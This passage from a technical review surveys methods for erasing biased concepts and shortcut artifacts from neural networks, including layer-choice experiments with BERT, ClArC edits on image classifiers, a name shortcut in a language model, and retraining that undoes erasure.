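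In *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them*, Joniak and Aizawa (2022) pruned BERT's attention heads to reduce gender bias and found that most of the pruning fell on intermediate layers. They then applied Kaneko and Bollegala's method to layers 1 to 4 only. On a stereotype test where 50 is ideal, the original model scored 62.8. The score was 58.5 with the method applied to layers 1 to 4, 61.5 with all layers and 60.9 with the last layer. In a variant that used every word in the sentence, the scores were 53.5 for layers 1 to 4, 56.9 for all layers and 61.6 for the last layer.

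But in the first variant, the band did not reduce bias on the three association tests. The scores were 1.04, 0.18 and 0.81 before the edit and 1.03, 0.33 and 0.84 after it. So whether the band was better depends on the measure of bias. Joniak and Aizawa also note that random variation between training runs affects such results.

These comparisons used models with at most 12 layers. In a later test on Llama 2 13B, Limisiewicz and colleagues varied the number of edited layers and got the best results by editing about a third of them, in the middle and upper part of the network but not the top two. They edited only the outputs of the feed-forward layers, so gender information already in the residual stream could bypass the edits.

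The best band of layers probably differs between models, because bias appears at different depths. *Large Language Model Bias Mitigation from the Perspective of Knowledge Editing* (2024) reports that the last layer contributes most to biased predictions in BERT, but the first layer contributes more in GPT-2 and Llama 2. *BiasEdit* (2025) traces gender bias in GPT-2 medium mainly to the feed-forward parts of lower layers. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) reports that the 50 most biased neurons in two parts of the feed-forward layers were spread over 12 to 22 layers, depending on the model.

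### One layer, a band or every layer

The table compares the three choices for LEACE, assuming that each edit covers the whole residual stream at every position.

| Layers edited | What it blocks | What it leaves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Linear reading of the concept at that layer | Nonlinear traces from which all later layers can re-derive the concept | One eraser to fit, and usually the least damage |
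| A band of layers | Linear reading at each edited layer | Nonlinear use inside blocks, and re-derivation after the band | Several erasers to fit in order, a search for the right band, and some loss of correlated features |
| Every layer | Linear reading at every edited point | Nonlinear use inside blocks, and traces spread across positions | An eraser for every layer, fitted in order, and the greatest risk of losing correlated features such as the diagnosis |

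## Tests on models that rely on artifacts and shortcuts

Most of the measurements so far concern part of speech, which a language model is supposed to use. An edit that targets a shortcut succeeds only if the model's answers stop depending on that shortcut. Researchers have tested this in image classifiers, a model that chooses between named options, and classifiers that predict a person's activity or profession.

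### Projecting an artifact out of an image classifier

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, introduced a family of edits called *Class Artifact Compensation* (ClArC). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. The methods start with a linear probe that separates images with the artifact from images without it at a chosen layer. If v is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, the edit is

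h′ = (I − vvᵀ)h + vvᵀz

The first term is the orthogonal projection that removes v. The second gives every image the same position along v as a reference point z. The choice of z separates two methods:

- *Projective ClArC* (P-ClArC) uses the average activation of images without the artifact. It inserts the edit into the finished network, and the later layers run with their old weights.
- *Augmentative ClArC* (A-ClArC) uses the average activation of images with the artifact. It adds the artifact to images of all classes and trains the later layers further, so that the artifact no longer helps to tell the classes apart.

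P-ClArC therefore erases the artifact at a single layer, and later layers could re-derive it from correlated cues. Anders and colleagues describe the method as suppressing the artifact, because the network cannot adapt its weights.

A probe's weights are often a poor guide to the direction that needs removing. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a replacement from later work by Pahde and colleagues:

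v = Cov(h, q) / Var(q)

where q is 1 for images with the artifact and 0 for the rest. By the covariance formula for a yes-or-no tag, this is exactly the difference between the two groups' average activations. Projecting it out therefore achieves linear guardedness on the images used for fitting.

But ClArC fits the direction v on images from a single class, so that v doesn't also capture the features of that class. If v were fitted on pneumonia films in the X-ray classifier, erasing it would keep a linear probe from detecting the hospital tag among those films, but not necessarily among healthy ones. Over all films together, a linear probe could still detect the tag, partly because the diagnosis is left intact and correlates with the tag.

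### Simple artifacts early, complex ones late

Anders and colleagues used A-ClArC to compare edits at different layers of VGG-16, an image network without skip connections. They chose four artifacts from ImageNet, each tied to one class: the cutting pattern in pictures of jigsaw puzzles, a border around photos of mountain bikes, a coloured pattern in photos of ocarinas, and mannequin heads in photos of stoles. In separate runs, they edited the input, layer 4 or layer 10 and trained the later layers for ten epochs. They then added the artifact's direction to the activations of every validation image at the edited layer.

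On images with the artifact added, the corrected networks were far more accurate than networks trained for equally long without the edit. The two were equally accurate on ordinary images. When the edit was made at the best layer, the artifact hardly lowered accuracy. The best layer was the input for the jigsaw pattern and layer 10 for the mannequin heads.

Anders and colleagues conclude that the best depth for erasing an artifact depends on its complexity. A simple linear change to the pixels can produce the jigsaw pattern, so the pattern is close to being a direction at the input. A head can have many shapes and positions, and the network has to build it from simpler features, which an earlier eraser would leave in place.

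The test added the same direction that the network had been trained to ignore, so it shows that the network ignored that direction, but not that it ignored the artifact. For the ocarinas, heat maps of the pixels that influenced the prediction suggested that the network still used part of the coloured pattern. The test also changed a different layer in each run, so the scores for different layers aren't strictly comparable. The experiment edited one layer at a time and did not train new probes on later layers, so it can't show whether the artifact returned there.

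Pasting the artifact into the image itself is a more direct test. Anders and colleagues did this after applying A-ClArC at the input:

- **Jigsaw pattern.** With the pattern on every validation image, the accuracy of the comparison network collapsed. The corrected network reached about 50%.
- **Chinese characters on photos of cartons.** The corrected network did clearly better than the comparison network.
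- **Watermark on photos of garbage trucks.** The correction made little difference, but the watermark had hardly affected the network in the first place.

A simpler experiment used handwritten digits, with 20% of the training images of one digit coloured. Accuracy was about 99% on similar test images but fell as low as 10% when every test digit had that colour. After A-ClArC, the networks did almost as well on the coloured digits as on the ordinary ones.

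### Choosing the layer with two validation images

Delzer and Bender warn that the choice of layer is crucial for P-ClArC and that finding the best one may take extensive tuning. P-ClArC changes every image's activations, including those of images without the artifact, so it is safe only at a layer where the artifact's direction is roughly perpendicular to the features the model should use. With a small dataset, there may be no such layer.

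One of Delzer and Bender's datasets contains microscope images of tissue from two hospitals, with a pink tint in one hospital's images and a purple tint in the other's. In one version, 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. With 1,000 images in total, the validation set had only two images of each rare combination of hospital and tissue type. Accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a comparison between layers could depend on a single image. They conclude that this scarcity makes tuning unreliable.

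They also warn against training the layers that come before the edit. Those layers may learn to represent the artifact along a new direction that v doesn't match, so the eraser no longer removes it. Unlike re-derivation and bypass, this failure happens only after someone changes the network's weights. The networks in this study were 18-layer ResNets, where an eraser also has to act after the skip connection's addition.

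*From Hope to Safety* (2023) takes another approach, called Right Reason ClArC, which trains the network to ignore v instead of projecting it out. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

(∇ₕ[m·f(h)]·v)²

Here f(h) is the vector of class scores that the later layers compute from the activation h, and m sets how much each class counts. The penalty is large if a small step along v would change the scores. According to Delzer and Bender's summary, this method beat both earlier versions of ClArC in most cases. But the penalty applies only to v at one layer, so it doesn't penalize the use of correlated cues in other directions by later layers.

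*Counterfactual knowledge distillation*, the most consistent method in Delzer and Bender's own comparison, adds to the training data instead of editing a layer. It changes training images until the classifier's answer flips, and a human expert or a second model checks whether the true class has changed too. If only the artifact has changed, the method adds the new image to the training data with its original label. The classifier then trains on examples in which relying on the artifact gives the wrong answer.

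### Switching off weights throughout an encoder

In *Debiasing surgeon*, Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024) edited many layers of an image encoder together and then measured what information reached its output. They kept the trained weights but learned which ones to switch off so that a probe on the output would fail to identify the artifact while the classifier still worked. This required a second set of training images in which the artifact and the label were unrelated.

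In one dataset, each handwritten digit had its own background colour in 99% of the original training images. The probe identified the colour 98.45% of the time before the edit and 15.74% of the time after about 46% of the weights were switched off. Guessing would give 10%. The model's accuracy at recognising digits on randomly coloured backgrounds rose from 88.46% to 97.79%.

The method was less successful on digits with two background colours, one on the left and one on the right. The probe's accuracy fell from 96.38% to 20.27% for the left colour and from 64.7% to 16.55% for the right one. But digit recognition also fell, from 58.9% to 36.37% averaged over all combinations of matching and mismatched colours.

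These results show that an edit spread over many layers can keep most of an artifact out of an encoder's output. They are weaker evidence about concept scrubbing, because Nahon and colleagues removed weights instead of directions. The same probe guided the edit and produced the final scores, so a newly trained probe might recover more of the artifact.

### A shortcut that several layers read

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studies a shortcut in Laya, a 421-million-parameter language model that scores answer options instead of generating text. Laya receives a text, a question and several options, each with a short name and a one-sentence description. A marker token precedes each option, and the model computes the option's score from the marker's final vector.

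The model is supposed to choose an option by its description. To test whether it does, Khan and colleagues moved each option's name to the next option's description and counted how often the model chose the option that now had the correct name. The released model did so on 52.7% of 951 questions, and a version they had trained further did so on 58.8%.

They then looked for the layers at which the markers get information from the names. At chosen layers, they blocked attention from each marker to the name of its own option. The table shows the results for the further-trained model on a sample of 320 questions. Laya has 28 layers, numbered from 0.

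| Layers with attention to the name blocked | Share of answers that follow the name |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| 12 to 15 | 57% |
| 16 only | 26% |
| 14 to 17 | 16% |
| 16 to 19 | 15% |
| 18 to 21 | 52% |
| All 28 | 4% |

Blocking layer 16 lowered the rate by 41.2 percentage points, the largest effect of any single layer. Blocking layers 14 to 17 together lowered it by 50.7 points, and accuracy with the original names stayed at 90%. Because no single layer matched the four-layer block, Khan and colleagues conclude that several layers read the name redundantly. The redundancy is uneven, though, since blocking layer 16 alone produced about four fifths of the four-layer effect.

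Redundant reading is a bypass through attention that several layers can each use. If attention to the name is blocked at layer 16, layer 17 can still copy it from the name tokens, which the edit did not touch. In re-derivation, by contrast, a later layer has to work out the name from leftover clues.

A single edit has the same effect in both cases. A later layer supplies the information that the edited layer no longer does, and the answer still depends on the shortcut. An experimenter could not distinguish the two cases from the answers alone.

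The remedies can differ, however, because a redundantly read feature may have a single source. Khan and colleagues ran each question once with the original names and once with the names swapped. At one layer, they copied the vectors of certain tokens from the original run into the swapped run and measured how much of the correct option's lead returned. The results below cover two of the four question types.

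| Tokens copied from the original run | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 4% | 41% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| Names | 93% | 90% | 56% | 17% | 0% |

Correcting the markers at layer 12 had almost no effect, because the wrong names were copied into them again over the next few layers. An eraser applied to the markers there would probably fail for the same reason. Correcting the name tokens at layer 12 fixed nearly everything, and so did correcting the markers at layer 20, after the copying had finished. A single edit can therefore work if it corrects the source before the information is copied to other tokens, or the destination afterwards. An X-ray film may not have a single source to edit, since most regions of a film can reveal the hospital.

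Khan and colleagues expected the model to read the names in its early layers. Before the experiment, they predicted that blocking attention in layers 0 to 7 would lower the rate by at least 15 points, but it changed the rate by at most 0.6 points.

Even the four-layer block left the model with a good deal of information about the names. When Khan and colleagues deleted all the descriptions, so that the model had only the names, it answered 83.8% of the 951 questions correctly. It answered 61.5% correctly with layers 14 to 17 blocked, and 12.7% with all layers blocked. The unblocked layers supplied enough information about the name to decide many questions when no description competed with it.

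Training against the shortcut also did not stop the model from using the names. Khan and colleagues trained another version on examples that included names attached to the wrong descriptions, and it followed the name on only 11% of the 320 questions. When they blocked attention to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, the rate rose to 56%. The training had apparently made the descriptions outweigh the names.

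Khan and colleagues also tried to erase the name from the markers by removing a probe's direction in groups of four layers. The rate did not change, but the edit altered the relevant scores even less than removing a random direction did. They suspect that the activations hardly vary along the probe's direction, which is the problem Jiang found with probes trained on rescaled coordinates. The test therefore doesn't show whether erasing the name would work.

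These results come from one model design and synthetic questions. A name is also a less clear-cut shortcut than a hospital tag, because it normally agrees with the description and is legitimate evidence about the answer.

### When the classifier is retrained after the edit

Training the part of the model after the edit can also bring back a removed feature. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) appears to show such a case. Its *concept bottleneck model* predicted which of 200 activities a photo showed. This kind of model first scores an image on many named concepts, such as "a kitchen" or "a necktie", and then predicts the class from those scores with a single linear layer.

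Tong and colleagues measured bias by how much more the predictions revealed about a person's gender than equally accurate predictions with random errors would. The original model scored 8.19% on this measure. They then removed the concepts most closely associated with gender and retrained the linear layer, but the bias did not fall. They suggest that the new layer used gender information in the scores of other concepts, though they did not measure this directly.

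Leaving the old layer in place and setting the removed concepts to zero worked slightly better. Removing the 50 concepts that best predicted gender lowered the bias measure by 0.5%, and removing 46 that a language model had rated as biased lowered it by 0.3%. Even the old layer remained almost as biased, so most of the gender information it used must have been in other concepts.

Retraining can reduce bias if the training objective discourages the use of gender. Tong and colleagues trained the linear layer against a second classifier that predicted gender from the layer's output. The bias measure fell from 8.19% to 6.87%, and accuracy fell from 41.51% to 40.06%.

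*LEACE* measured the effect of retraining more directly in an experiment on biographies. The researchers used the LEACE method to erase gender from BERT's final vector for each biography, then trained a linear classifier to predict the person's profession from the erased vector. They measured bias as the gap in true positive rates between women and men. For nurses, this is the difference between the shares of female and male nurses whom the classifier correctly identifies. They combined the gaps for all professions by taking their root mean square.

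| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After erasure | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After erasure, refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but undid about 65% of the reduction in the gap. The paper describes the classifier in the middle row as also fitted to the erased vectors. This leaves some doubt about that row, because the contrast with refitting makes sense only if the researchers fitted that classifier to the original vectors.

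The refitted classifier could use gender without violating LEACE's guarantee. As with the hospital tag and the diagnosis, the representations of women's and men's biographies can have equal averages overall and still differ within a profession, and a classifier trained for accuracy may use that difference.

In both studies, training gave the final classifier new weights after the edit. Re-derivation happens in a frozen network, whose later layers can only apply computations they already perform, whereas retraining can find new ones. If the owner of the X-ray classifier erases the hospital tag and then trains the later layers further on the original films, the training will again reward any cue that reveals the hospital, because the hospital still predicts pneumonia in those films.
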